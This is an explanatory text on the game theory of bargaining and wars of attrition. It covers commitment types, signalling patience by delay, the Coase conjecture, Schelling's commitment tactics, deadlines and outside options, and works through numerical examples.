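Economists have mostly looked for a reason to expect the weaker side to give in, where weaker means having the higher cost relative to the prize. One approach reasons backward from the last date at which fighting could make sense. Pankaj Ghemawat and Barry Nalebuff used it in a 1985 model of two firms leaving a declining industry. In our example, the town might be losing people, so that even as the only shop, B could not make a profit after eight years and A could not after ten. A month before the eight-year mark, A knows that B will close within a month, so A will bear another month of losses to get two years as the only shop. B can see this and closes a month early. The same argument applies to each earlier month, so B closes as soon as the two shops begin to lose money.

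Hendricks and colleagues add that in most economic settings with a fixed end date, the equilibrium with random quitting also disappears. It survives only if both sides reach, at exactly the same time, the point where staying to the end is as good as quitting, which is unlikely unless the two sides are identical.

The other approach adds a small chance that a player will not act rationally. In *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"* (working paper 1986, journal version 1989), Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson gave each player a fixed "irrational" strategy that it might follow. For some choices of that strategy, the only equilibrium is one in which the more impatient player concedes immediately.

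Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1986 model of exit gave a more ordinary reason why a player might never quit. Each firm is unsure of its rival's costs, and there is some chance that the rival makes a profit even while both are in the market, in which case it has no reason to leave. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, took the idea from an earlier draft of that paper and applied it to animals. In their basic model, each animal knows only its own valuation of the prize. There is a continuum of equilibria, and in many of them one class of animal is aggressive and the other passive. If there is some chance that an animal becomes enraged and fights to the death, only one equilibrium remains.

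### A race between concession rates

Suppose that A's owner and B's owner each have a 1% chance of being the type who will never close, whatever it costs. Economists call such an owner a commitment type. In bargaining over shares, the term means a bargainer who never goes below a fixed demand. Levin shows that the war of attrition has only one equilibrium if there is even a small chance of commitment types.

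After the first moment, the concession rates are still 0.4 a month for A and 0.1 for B, because those are the rates that keep the other side's ordinary owner indifferent. But the quitting can't continue for ever now. Eventually every ordinary owner would have closed, and a shop that was still open would have to belong to a commitment type. At a rate of 0.4 a month, the probability that A is still open falls to 1% after

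ln(100)/0.4 = 4.605/0.4 = 11.5 months

For B, at a rate of 0.1 a month, it takes 4.605/0.1 = 46.1 months.

In equilibrium, both sides must reach this point at the same time. If A reached it first, an ordinary B would know that A was never going to close, and would close immediately. But an ordinary A who foresaw this would wait for B to close rather than close just before, so not all of A's ordinary owners would have closed by then, which contradicts the assumption that A had reached this point.

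B can't catch up by closing at a faster rate, because then A would rather wait than close. B can catch up only by closing with some probability q at the very start. That probability has to bring B's chance of still being open after 11.5 months down to 1%:

(1 − q) × e^(−0.1 × 11.5) = 0.01

(1 − q) × 0.316 = 0.01

q = 1 − 0.0316 = 0.968

B therefore closes at once with about 97% probability. An ordinary A now gains about £9,700 on average, compared with nothing in the random equilibrium.

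The same concession rates that made A lose four times out of five now work in A's favour. Because an ordinary A would probably have closed within a few months, each month that A stays open is strong evidence that its owner is committed. An ordinary B closes slowly, so B's staying open is much weaker evidence. B would take so much longer than A to look committed that it nearly always gives up at the start. In the 3% of cases where it doesn't, the probability that B is committed jumps from 1% to 32%, and from then on A is again the side more likely to close next.

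How often the weaker side quits at once depends on how much weaker it is and how rare commitment types are. The table gives the probability that B closes at the start, with A's cost fixed at £1,000 a month and both prizes at £10,000.

| B's cost per month | Each side committed with 10% chance | With 1% chance | With 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,100 | 19% | 34% | 57% |
| £2,000 | 68% | 90% | 99% |
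| £4,000 | 82% | 97% | 99.9% |

When B's costs are only 10% higher than A's, B usually doesn't close at once unless commitment types are very rare. As the probability of commitment types approaches zero, B's chance of closing at once approaches 100%, however small the cost difference is.

These figures also assume that both sides are equally likely to be committed. If A's chance of being committed stayed at 1%, B's would have to be about 32% for the two to compete on equal terms. Gieczewski notes that if one side might be committed, however improbably, and the other certainly isn't, the second must surrender immediately. A would therefore lose, despite its lower costs, if it were the side that certainly wasn't committed. Most real disputants probably can't estimate such small probabilities, so the result is hard to apply with much confidence when the two sides' costs are close.

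### Being thought weaker

In Levin's example, each side knows the other's costs and prize. Myatt studies a contest in which each side knows how much it values the prize but has only a general idea of how much the other side does. In the limit, the side that seems weaker beforehand almost always quits immediately, even if it values the prize more.

The weaker side may quit at once because only someone with a very high valuation would carry out a threat to fight for a long time. The longer the threatened fight, the greater the relative odds that the stronger-seeming side is the one with such a valuation. Strength therefore depends more on the chance of an extreme valuation than on the average. If valuations follow normal distributions, the side whose valuation is more uncertain counts as stronger, even if its average valuation is lower.

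To check whether the result depended on one kind of irrational player, Myatt tried three changes to the game. In the first, each player has a small chance of being unable to quit. In the second, the winner pays part of the cost of the longer fight it had planned. In the third, the game has a distant time limit, after which chance decides who gets the prize. The weaker-seeming side quits at once in all three as the change becomes vanishingly small.

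With more realistic changes, the weaker-seeming side quits quickly but not instantly. In one of Myatt's examples, fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1 per unit of time, the two sides value the prize at 1 and 2/3 on average, and the time limit is 10. A weaker-seeming player with the median valuation for its side has a 37% chance of valuing the prize more than its opponent does, and still wins 15% of the time.

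### Weak sides that keep fighting

If the weaker side quits at once, long wars between unequal opponents should be rare. *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (Agastya and McAfee, 2006) argues that such wars are more common than even contests. Its examples include France's wars in Vietnam and Algeria, the American war in Vietnam, and Netscape's fight with Microsoft over web browsers. Some of the smaller sides had tight budgets that should have made them quit early, but they kept going, and in Vietnam and Algeria they won.

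The side that loses more money each month can still be the stronger one, because the stakes may differ more than the costs. Agastya and McAfee observe that the smaller side is often fighting for its existence, while the larger one will survive a defeat. Suppose being the only shop is worth £50,000 to B, whose whole livelihood is the shop, and £10,000 to A, who owns several others. If B's monthly cost is 8% of its prize and A's is 10%, B loses four times as much money as A, but A is the weaker side. With a 1% chance that each side is committed to staying open, A closes at once with a probability of 60%. Someone who compared only the monthly losses would wrongly expect B to close first, which is an easy mistake in a real dispute because losses are usually easier to measure than stakes.

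Different stakes can explain why the apparently weaker side wins, but not why the fighting goes on for years. Agastya and McAfee model a war as a tug of war, a series of battles in which each side chooses how much effort to make. They assume that losing the war is worse than having it continue without a result, so a side that expects to lose may still fight to delay the defeat. Impatience then gives it a reason to hold out, because a loss next year matters less to it than the same loss today. Some of these wars end in a draw, with the front stuck in a region where neither side thinks another battle is worth the effort.

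*One-Sided Games in a War of Attrition* (Asako, 2015) considers a war in which only one side can be defeated outright, such as a state's war against a terrorist group. If the state knows how fragile the group is, and the group is fragile enough, the group gives up immediately. In the two-shop example, A would wait for B to go bankrupt if the chance of that were above 10% a month, since A would be paying £1,000 for more than a 10% chance of £10,000. If A doesn't know how fragile B is, A may fight for a while, grow more pessimistic as B survives, and then give up even though B could never have defeated it. A may even give up sooner if B's costs are higher, because only a robust B would have chosen to fight at that cost.

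### When circumstances change

The monthly costs in the two-shop example are fixed, but in a real price war neither firm can predict its market share or how much new money it can raise. In Gieczewski's model, costs change unpredictably, both sides see the changes, and whatever hurts one side helps the other. The model has only one equilibrium. Both sides fight while conditions stay within a middle range, and when conditions leave that range, the side hurt by the change surrenders.

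Neither side quits at random in this model. Each keeps fighting while conditions are in the middle range because they may improve. Either side can win, but a lower cost or a larger prize raises a side's chances. The general claim about the cost of waiting therefore holds only in terms of probability, and the sides do fight before one quits. If conditions change extremely slowly, the model again predicts that the weaker side surrenders at once. The result also requires conditions to become so extreme, at least occasionally, that one side would enjoy continuing the fight or the other would be forced out.

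Gieczewski suggests a way to tell this kind of war from one over reputation. If two firms are fighting because each hopes the other will think it stubborn, credibly disclosing their accounts to each other could end the war immediately. Disclosure would make no difference if both are waiting for their luck to change.

The prediction changes again if both sides' fortunes rise and fall together, as when industry-wide demand fluctuates. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, concluded that if two firms would get different amounts by leaving, there is no equilibrium with random quitting and so no real attrition. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, found that the earlier researchers had overlooked one kind of random strategy, in which a firm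 may quit each time demand falls to one particular level.

In their example, the apparently tougher firm is again the first at risk of leaving. It would get less by selling its assets, and so has more reason to stay, but it may quit at that level, while its rival leaves for certain only if demand falls lower still. This equilibrium adds to the list of possible outcomes, but it can be tested. As demand falls towards the level at which the tougher firm might quit, that firm's market value should drop to what its assets would fetch, while its rival's value rises to a peak.

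## Delay as a signal when patience is private

In Rubinstein's 1982 model, two bargainers with ordinary time preferences settle at once because each knows exactly what the other will accept. If Aruna is selling to Mohan and doesn't know how patient he is, she can't work out what he will accept. Mohan can say he is in no hurry, but he would say so even if he had to leave his flat on Friday. Waiting is more convincing because it is harder on a desperate buyer than on a relaxed one.

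### How long a patient side has to wait

Suppose Mohan gets 0.5 of the surplus today if Aruna thinks he is impatient, and would get 0.8 if she thought he was patient. An impatient Mohan loses 10% a month from delay and a patient one loses 1%, both compounded continuously. To prove that he is patient, he has to wait long enough that an impatient Mohan would rather have taken 0.5 at the start. If the wait is T months, the condition is

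0.8 × e^(−0.1T) ≤ 0.5

T ≥ ln(0.8/0.5)/0.1 = 4.7 months

A patient Mohan is willing to wait that long. After 4.7 months, his 0.8 is worth 0.8 × e^(−0.047) = 0.763 to him today, so he gives up 0.037 to get the better terms. He would gain from any wait shorter than 47 months.

Aruna also loses from the signal, since she has to wait for her 0.2. If her share loses 10% of its value with each month of delay, it is worth 0.125 to her today, so she loses 0.075, twice what Mohan loses. Together they lose about 11% of the surplus. If Mohan is impatient, he settles at once and they lose nothing, so if half of all buyers are patient, the average loss is 5.6%.

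Signalling can even leave patient buyers worse off. A patient buyer who signals by waiting gets 0.763. Suppose instead that nobody could signal and Aruna gave every buyer the same terms, based on the proportion of patient buyers. If half were patient, each buyer would get 0.65, so a patient buyer would do better by signalling. If 90% were patient, each would get 0.77, which is more than a patient buyer gets by waiting. But once Aruna treats a quick agreement as a sign of impatience, a patient buyer has to wait or accept 0.5.

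The signal costs more when the impatient buyer is harder to put off. In this table, a patient buyer always loses 1% a month.

| Impatient buyer's loss per month | Wait needed, in months | Value today of the patient buyer's 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 9.4 | 0.73 |
| 2% | 23.5 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 47.0 | 0.50 |

### Testing a rival's patience

The example takes the terms of 0.5 and 0.8 as given. Rubinstein (1985) derived the terms in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, from alternating offers in which player 1 knows only the odds that player 2 is patient or impatient. The solution is usually unique and depends on those odds. If player 2 is probably patient, player 1 offers enough to satisfy even a patient opponent, and they agree at once. If player 2 is probably impatient, player 1 offers less. An impatient opponent accepts,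 while a patient one refuses and makes a counter-offer in the next round, which player 1 accepts.

This delay lasts only one round, and player 1 gains very little from the test when rounds are short. Suppose Mohan could get 0.8 tomorrow by refusing today. Even if a delayed share loses 10% of its value to him each month, waiting a day reduces it by only a third of 1%, so he will refuse anything below about 0.797. Aruna has to treat him almost as if she knew he was patient. In a 2011 draft, *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* describes a general pattern in which, when offers come quickly, the uninformed player does as badly as against the strongest possible opponent and there is virtually no delay.

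Rubinstein got a single solution by restricting how player 1 may interpret unexpected moves. In *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (2015), the published version of that draft, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti note that the game has many equilibria without such restrictions. They narrow the set of equilibria by adding a tiny chance that either player is a commitment type. Considerable delay returns if the informed player can also delay making the first offer.

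Player 1 might also stop bargaining to investigate the opponent's patience. In *Information collection in bargaining* (2009), a player who is already quite sure of it generally doesn't investigate, but in some cases a less certain player keeps gathering information until sure enough to make an offer. This causes delay even though neither player is trying to signal.

A bargainer's actual patience may matter less than what the other side believes about it. Kim and colleagues measured some participants' time preferences after the bargaining and found that these barely predicted how much those participants had demanded.

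### Breaking off talks

In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry (1987) let the players choose how long to wait between offers. They found equilibria in which delay signals strength and does not vanish as the minimum time between offers shrinks.

In this model the seller is unsure how much the buyer values the good. This has much the same effect as unknown patience, because at any given discount rate a buyer who expects a larger gain loses more money from each month of delay. Suppose a machine costs the seller nothing and is worth either £10,000 or £4,000 to the buyer, and each month of delay reduces the value of a deal to both sides by 10%. If the seller knew the buyer's value, they would split the surplus about equally, at a price of about £5,000 if the machine was worth £10,000 to the buyer and £2,000 if it was worth £4,000.

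The seller asks for £5,000. A buyer with the higher value accepts and gains £5,000. Pretending to have the lower value would gain that buyer £8,000, but only after a wait. To remove the incentive to pretend, the wait must be long enough to make the £8,000 worth only £5,000. The ratio is the same as in the earlier example, so this again takes 4.7 months. A buyer with the lower value therefore breaks off talks for 4.7 months and then offers £2,000, which the seller accepts. By then each side's £2,000 gain is worth only £1,250, so the delay destroys 37.5% of the £4,000 surplus. The delay happens only if the seller thinks the higher value is likely enough. Otherwise the seller may ask for £2,000 at the start.

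Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, point out that delay works as a signal only if the buyer cannot be reached during the wait. Once the buyer breaks off talks for 4.7 months, the seller knows that the machine is worth only £4,000 to that buyer, and both would gain by settling for £2,000 immediately. But if they could, a buyer with the higher value would also break off talks, and the signal would fail. Few negotiators in ordinary business can make themselves unreachable for months.

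If the two sides can always talk, a buyer may prefer not to make a serious offer, because it would suggest that the buyer values the good highly and the seller could use that information to charge more. Ausubel and colleagues describe equilibria in which the buyer never makes a serious offer and only accepts or refuses the seller's. When the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, and both sides discount at 10% a year, this holds whenever offers come less than 21 months apart.

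### When both sides are unsure

Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992) opens with a 1969 news report from the Korean truce talks at Panmunjom. An American general was waiting for a North Korean general to propose a recess. They sat with their arms folded for four and a half hours, until the North Korean walked out without a word.

In Cramton's model, a buyer and a seller know their own valuations but not each other's, and either can make the first offer. Both begin by waiting. The side with more to gain loses more from delay, so it makes the first offer, and the timing reveals its valuation. The other side either accepts or waits long enough to prove that it needs better terms and then makes a counter-offer, which the first side accepts, so they never need more than two offers.

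For example, suppose each side knows only that the other's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to £100,000. The seller values the item at £10,000 and the buyer at £40,000, and both discount future gains by 10% a month. If they can respond to each other almost instantly, then under Cramton's formulas the seller waits three months and asks for £40,000. The buyer refuses, waits another 6.9 months and offers £25,000, which the seller accepts. By then the £30,000 surplus is worth about £11,000. At an ordinary interest rate of 10% a year, the two waits would last almost ten years, much longer than people usually haggle over a sale.

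Averaged over all possible valuations, delay in this example wastes about 44% of the gains from trade. Some loss is unavoidable. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining procedure can capture every gain when the two sides aren't sure that any gain exists. With these valuations, the best possible procedure loses 16%. Under that procedure, the two sides must trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by more than £25,000, and must give up smaller gains even when they know those gains exist.

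The theorem doesn't apply when only patience is private. If both sides know that the house is worth £50,000 to Aruna and £70,000 to Mohan, they could avoid delay by trading immediately at £60,000, whatever their discount rates. Unknown patience therefore doesn't make delay inevitable, though it can cause delay under some bargaining procedures.

Watson (1998), in *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, studies players who are unsure of each other's discount rates and calculates the range of payoffs each could get. A player's lowest payoff is what she would get if everyone knew that she was her most impatient possible type and her opponent was his most patient.

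Watson's main result is that slight doubt about a bargainer's patience can hurt her but not help her. Suppose Aruna and Mohan both discount at 1% a year and are almost certain of each other's rate. If they were completely certain, they would split the surplus equally. If Mohan sees a slight chance that Aruna discounts at only 0.2%, her share doesn't rise above a half, but if he sees a slight chance that she discounts at 5%, it could fall to nearly a sixth, the share she would get if he knew her rate was 5%. If he would treat any unexpected refusal as proof of impatience, she may have to accept poor terms to avoid seeming impatient.

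By contrast, a slight chance of being a commitment type, an owner who never closes, helped the stronger shop enormously in the war of attrition. Such an owner is very different from a patient bargainer, who will still accept a good enough offer.

### When waiting proves nothing

Delay can't distinguish two types of buyer if it costs them the same. Suppose each month of delay costs a buyer £500 in legal fees and nothing else, whether the buyer values the machine at £10,000 or £4,000. Waiting six months for a £3,000 price cut is then equally worthwhile for both types. Cramton notes that bargaining with only fixed costs of this kind ends after a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

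Waiting also proves nothing if the other side doesn't notice it or can attribute it to something else. Cramton assumes that both players see every move. If Mohan's bank takes six weeks to approve his mortgage, Aruna learns nothing about his patience from the delay, because an impatient buyer would have had to wait as long.

Even a wait that both sides notice has no fixed meaning when there are several equilibria. In the first example, any wait between 4.7 and 47 months could serve as proof of patience if Aruna took a shorter one as a sign of impatience. At 47 months, a patient Mohan would gain nothing from signalling. Cramton describes his equilibrium as one of a continuum. Laboratory evidence doesn't settle what a wait means either. A bargaining lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) reports that private information changes how people play in classic experiments, but finds no strong evidence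 that they follow the theory's equilibria.

The uninformed side's outside options can also limit signaling through delay. In Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, a seller can stop bargaining and sell on the open market. A low-valuation buyer then has less scope to signal by waiting, because the seller may leave. As a result, a high-valuation buyer no longer always accepts the first offer, and the seller can be worse off than if the open market were unavailable.

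### Why a patient seller may get almost nothing

In 1972, the economist Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose nearly all its market power if it could change its price quickly. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985) proved a version of this in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*. The same mathematics applies to a seller bargaining with one buyer whose valuation is private.

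They give an example with two equal groups of customers, who value the product at 3 and 1. Production costs nothing, and a round's delay halves the value of any gain. If the seller could promise never to change the price, it would charge 3 and earn 3 per pair of customers. Without that promise, the seller would want to cut the price to 1 once the keener customers had bought, so that everyone else would buy too. The keener customers foresee this and will pay no more than 2 now, which gives them a gain of 1. Waiting to pay 1 would give them a gain of 2, which the delay halves to 1. The seller therefore gets 2 in the first round and 1 in the second, worth 2.5 in total after the second payment is halved for delay.

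When the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the seller has more opportunities to cut the price. Suppose the seller has no costs and makes all the offers, and both sides have a discount factor of δ. In the simplest equilibrium, the opening price is

√(1 − δ)/(1 + √(1 − δ))

If δ is 0.75, the seller asks for 0.33, then 0.22, then 0.15, and so on. A buyer who values the good at 0.67 gains 0.33 by accepting the first price. Waiting for the second price would gain the buyer 0.44 one round later, which is also worth 0.33 today, so only buyers with higher values accept at once.

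| δ | Opening price | Seller's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.998 (10% a year, weekly offers) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.9997 (10% a year, daily offers) | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A seller who could commit to a price of 0.5 forever would earn 0.25, whatever the value of δ. Without that commitment, the seller gains by cutting the price after a buyer refuses 0.5, because the refusal reveals that the buyer has a lower value. When δ is near 0, the next round is worth so little that the buyer won't wait for the cut. When δ is 0.99, the buyer loses almost nothing by waiting a round and knows that a cut is coming. If the seller can make offers more often, the next cut comes sooner, so the opening price has to be lower.

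This limits what patience can do for a seller, but patience still helps. Solving the same model with separate discount factors gives these opening prices:

| | Buyer's δ = 0.75 | Buyer's δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's δ = 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Seller's δ = 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

Against the same buyer, a more patient seller always charges more. Sellers who are much more patient than the buyer earn 0.36 on average, which is more than they would earn by fixing the price at 0.5. They earn more because an impatient buyer with a high value pays extra to avoid waiting. But if both sides become more patient together, the seller earns less.

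The conjecture also depends on how buyers form their expectations. *Foundations of dynamic monopoly and the coase conjecture* (1986), the published version, proves it for stationary strategies, in which a buyer's decision depends only on the current price. Ausubel and colleagues describe other equilibria in which the seller opens near 0.5 and lowers the price very slowly. If the seller ever cuts it faster, buyers expect the low prices that Coase predicted and refuse to pay more. To avoid losing sales at higher prices, the seller keeps to the slow cuts, and expected revenue can be close to 0.25 even with very frequent offers.

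That option disappears if the seller knows that the buyer's value exceeds the good's cost by at least some fixed amount. If the lowest possible value is 0.3, the seller will eventually charge 0.3 and end the bargaining. The buyer expects this, so when offers come quickly, the buyer won't pay much more than 0.3 even at the start. Ausubel and colleagues conclude that in this case long delays can occur in the model only if something limits how often the seller can make offers, or if one side is much more impatient than the other.

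## Commitments, deadlines and other answers to a patient rival

If Aruna discounts at 1% a year and Mohan at 5%, and they exchange offers quickly, Mohan pays £66,667 for the house and keeps only £3,333 of the £20,000 surplus. He probably can't make himself more patient, but he can limit what he is free to accept, arrange to speak last, send someone else to bargain, look for another house, or make delay more expensive for Aruna. Any of these can help him more than patience would, though most also risk losing the sale.

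### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." One of the essay's examples is a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party. Suppose Mohan agrees to forfeit £15,000 to a friend if he pays more than £55,000. At any higher price, he would gain less than £15,000 from the house and lose £15,000 on the bet, so he would rather not buy. Aruna can sell to him at £55,000 and gain £5,000, or not sell to him at all. Her patience no longer helps, because waiting can't bring a better price.

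The penalty has to be large enough. If Mohan stood to forfeit only £10,000, he would still gain by paying anything up to £60,000, so Aruna could hold out for that. She must also know about the bet, and Mohan must be unable to cancel it. But Aruna could offer the friend £100 to release Mohan, and warn that she will otherwise sell at £55,000, leaving the friend with nothing. Schelling suggests betting with several people, because it would cost more to bring them all into the negotiation.

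Reputation can commit a negotiator just as a bet can. Schelling describes union officials who persuade their members that the employer can afford $2 an hour, and even that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. If the employer then offers $1.60, the officials can't accept without risking their jobs.

If anyone could make a binding commitment just by announcing it, whoever spoke first would win. But if Aruna and Mohan bargain by letter, each may sign a commitment before the other's arrives. If she has bound herself to accept no less than £65,000 and he has bound himself to pay no more than £55,000, there is no sale.

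In 1982, the economist Vincent Crawford modelled bargainers whose commitments may fail. Both make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. If neither backs down, they never agree. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, recounts the surprising result that every equilibrium includes some risk of impasse when large losses from backing down are unlikely. An aggressive demand is a good gamble if the rival will probably be able to back down, so both sides are tempted to make one. Incompatible demands are much more dangerous when commitments are likely to hold, which gives both sides a stronger reason to avoid them.

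Most real commitments are partial. Muthoo's chapter *Commitment Tactics* (2009) treats them as positions that a bargainer can abandon at a price. In one of Muthoo's models, both sides know the price, and it rises with the size of the retreat. Suppose that each £1 of retreat from a public demand costs Aruna an extra £k₁ and Mohan an extra £k₂, in embarrassment or lost business. If we add the bargaining weights of 5 and 1 that come from their discount rates, they make compatible demands in the ratio

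Aruna's share : Mohan's share = 5(1 + k₁) : (1 + k₂)

If Aruna can back down at no cost and Mohan loses £4 for every £1 he gives up, they split the surplus equally. Neither has to back down, so neither pays anything. But if Aruna also makes a public demand, and loses £1 for every £1 she gives up, Mohan keeps his half only if his own loss rises to £9 for every £1.

### Being thought stubborn

A bargainer who cannot bind himself may still benefit if the other side thinks he might never yield. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) builds a theory of bargaining on this possibility. To illustrate it, we can suppose that the two shops are now negotiating how to share the profits of a merger, and that each month of delay reduces the value of A's share by 5% and of B's by 20%.

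First, each side announces a demand. Say that both ask for 60%. Each has a 1% chance of being a commitment type.

After that, an ordinary bargainer can either keep insisting or give in. A small concession doesn't help, because it proves that the side making it is flexible. The other side may still be a commitment type, so it has no reason to concede, and the flexible side soon accepts its demand in full. Abreu and Gul prove that this holds when both sides can make offers frequently, whatever the order of the offers. The negotiation therefore becomes a war of attrition.

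B can get 40% of the profits by giving in now. Waiting a month costs B a fifth of that, or 8% of the profits. B gains 20% of the profits if A gives in first, so A's concession rate is 8/20 = 0.4 a month. Waiting costs A only 2% of the profits a month, so B's rate is 2/20 = 0.1 a month. Both rates are the same as before.

Each side gains reputation by not yielding. The probability that A is a commitment type grows by about 49% a month while A holds out, and the probability for B by only about 11%. If both start at 1%, B loses the race between concession rates, as before, and nearly always gives in at the start. To avoid this, B would have to start with a reputation that could reach certainty as soon as A's, at its own slower rate:

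0.01^(0.1/0.4) = 0.01^(1/4) = 0.32

This is the 32% that B needed in the earlier contest to match A's 1%. With only a 10% chance, B would still give in at once about two thirds of the time.

Demands also affect the race, because a greedy demand leaves the other side with little to lose by waiting. If A asked for 90% and B for 50%, B's reputation would grow faster than A's, even though B is four times as impatient. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, describe a variant by Shinsuke Kambe in which each side chooses any demand and then, with its own known probability, becomes unable to lower it. The two sides choose compatible demands that would make the race a tie, and settle at once. With the same discount rates, B's share depends on the two probabilities as follows.

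| Chance that A becomes committed | Chance that B becomes committed | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 23% |

If B has a 32% chance of being committed, its reputation exactly offsets its impatience, and B gets half. But in the three rows where B is ten times as likely as A to be committed, its share still falls as commitment becomes rarer, towards the 20% it would get in Rubinstein's game.

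Patience becomes decisive again as both chances shrink, because B's tenfold advantage is a fixed head start. At rates of 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, it saves B 23 months. When the chances are 1% for A and 10% for B, A needs 11.5 months to look certain and B needs 23. When they are one in a million and one in 100,000, A needs 35 months and B needs 115. The longer the race, the less the head start matters compared with the speed at which each reputation grows, which depends on the other side's impatience.

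Abreu and Gul prove that when commitment types are very rare on both sides and could make almost any demand, the delay also disappears, and each side's share is inversely proportional to its discount rate. An impatient side can therefore gain from seeming stubborn only if others think it reasonably likely to be stubborn, and much more likely than its rival. A small family firm with a history of walking out of talks might meet both conditions. The result is also less secure when the two sides have different priorities and hide them. Pęski (2021), in *War-of-Attrition with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, gives an example in which several equilibria return.

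### Deadlines and final offers

In the earlier example of a firm deadline a year away, Mohan got nearly everything if he made the last offer, even though he was less patient than Aruna. An impatient buyer like Mohan would therefore like to create a deadline, perhaps by getting a mortgage offer that expires on March 31. This works only if Aruna believes he can't renew the mortgage offer, and if he can leave her no time to make a counteroffer.

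In Schelling's version, a negotiator sends a final offer and then becomes unreachable, so that only the other side can still save the deal. This is risky because Mohan may not know Aruna's lowest price. If he offers £52,000 and she needs £53,000, they lose a surplus of £17,000 over a difference of £1,000. A final offer also has to be believable. Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, separates it into a threat to make no further concessions and a threat to leave. In this model, ordinary negotiators can make both threats credible because some people are obstinate enough to carry them out.

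Even a deadline that nobody controls can help the impatient side. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning 2016) models a deal that will expire before some final date, but neither side knows exactly when. If commitment types are very rare and stick to fixed demands, the two sides split the surplus according to the Nash bargaining solution, however impatient either is. For Mohan, that would mean half of the surplus instead of a sixth. When commitment types are so rare, neither side can convince the other that it is stubborn until shortly before the final date. By then, waiting another day hurts mainly because the deal might expire, a risk both sides share equally, so their discount rates hardly matter. Patience can matter again if commitment types may change their demands over time. The model also predicts that many deals come at the start or just before the deadline, and that some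 talks fail.

Refusing an offer can itself create a commitment. According to Rachmilevitch's *Repeated bargaining* (2017), Fershtman and Seidmann studied this in 1993 by assuming that a player who rejects a share will never later accept a smaller one. Suppose that two rounds remain before a deadline, a coin toss decides who makes each offer, and each round of delay reduces both sides' payoffs by 1%. If Aruna makes the first offer, Mohan can refuse it and still be sure of at least that share in the last round, with an even chance of getting everything. He will therefore refuse anything below 98%. Aruna does better to offer him nothing and wait for the next coin toss. Neither makes a serious offer until the last round, when the coin toss decides who gets the surplus.

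### Sending an agent

An agent can supply the commitment that Mohan lacks. Schelling's example is a buyer's agent whose board has authorised a fixed maximum price and can't meet again for months, so the agent can truthfully say that a higher price is impossible. Mohan could give an agent a limit of £55,000 and then leave the country, but the limit won't persuade Aruna if she thinks the agent can phone him. Also, if her lowest price turns out to be £58,000, the agent has to turn down a purchase that would have gained Mohan up to £12,000.

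An agent can also have different incentives from the person they represent. Schelling points out that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than a driver can, because it has to protect its reputation in later cases. But an estate agent who earns 1.5% has good reason to settle, even if Aruna, the seller, is very patient. The agent loses only £75 if her house sells for £60,000 instead of £65,000, but loses £900 if it doesn't sell at £60,000.

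### Finding a better alternative

Under the outside option principle, another house helps Mohan only if it would gain him more than the £3,333 he would get by bargaining. If he finds one that would gain him £8,000, Aruna has to lower her price to £62,000. The search leaves him better off if it costs less than £4,667, and unlike a commitment, it doesn't put the original deal at risk.

An alternative can also protect a bargainer against a stubborn rival. Suppose patience would give A 80% of the merger profits and B 20%. A might be committed to demanding 90%, leaving B 10%, but B could get the equivalent of 15% elsewhere. B would leave once convinced that A would never yield, so an A that isn't committed gains nothing by pretending to be. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel in which both sides have such alternatives. Neither tries to build a reputation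 for stubbornness, and they settle at once on the split that their patience implies. The alternatives protect B from A's stubbornness, but they also stop B from using stubbornness to make up for its own impatience.

Bargaining can fail when alternatives are private. *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning, 2022) models a seller who doesn't know what alternatives the buyer has. There is little delay, but the buyer sometimes leaves even though both would have gained from a sale.

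### Making the rival pay for delay

In the frequent-offer model, Aruna and Mohan agree on the split at which delay costs them equal amounts. Mohan can therefore improve his terms by raising her cost of delay or lowering his own, and a payment from her to him does both.

Suppose an earlier contract makes Aruna pay Mohan £5 for every week until they agree. This raises her cost of delay by £260 a year and lowers his by the same amount. Their costs are equal when Aruna gets £8,000 of the surplus. She loses £80 a year from discounting and £260 in payments, while Mohan loses £600 from discounting and receives £260, so each loses £340 a year. The price falls from £66,667 to £58,000. If Aruna had to pay the £5 to a third party instead, the price would fall only to £62,333. If she had to pay Mohan £10 a week, the formula would give him the whole surplus.

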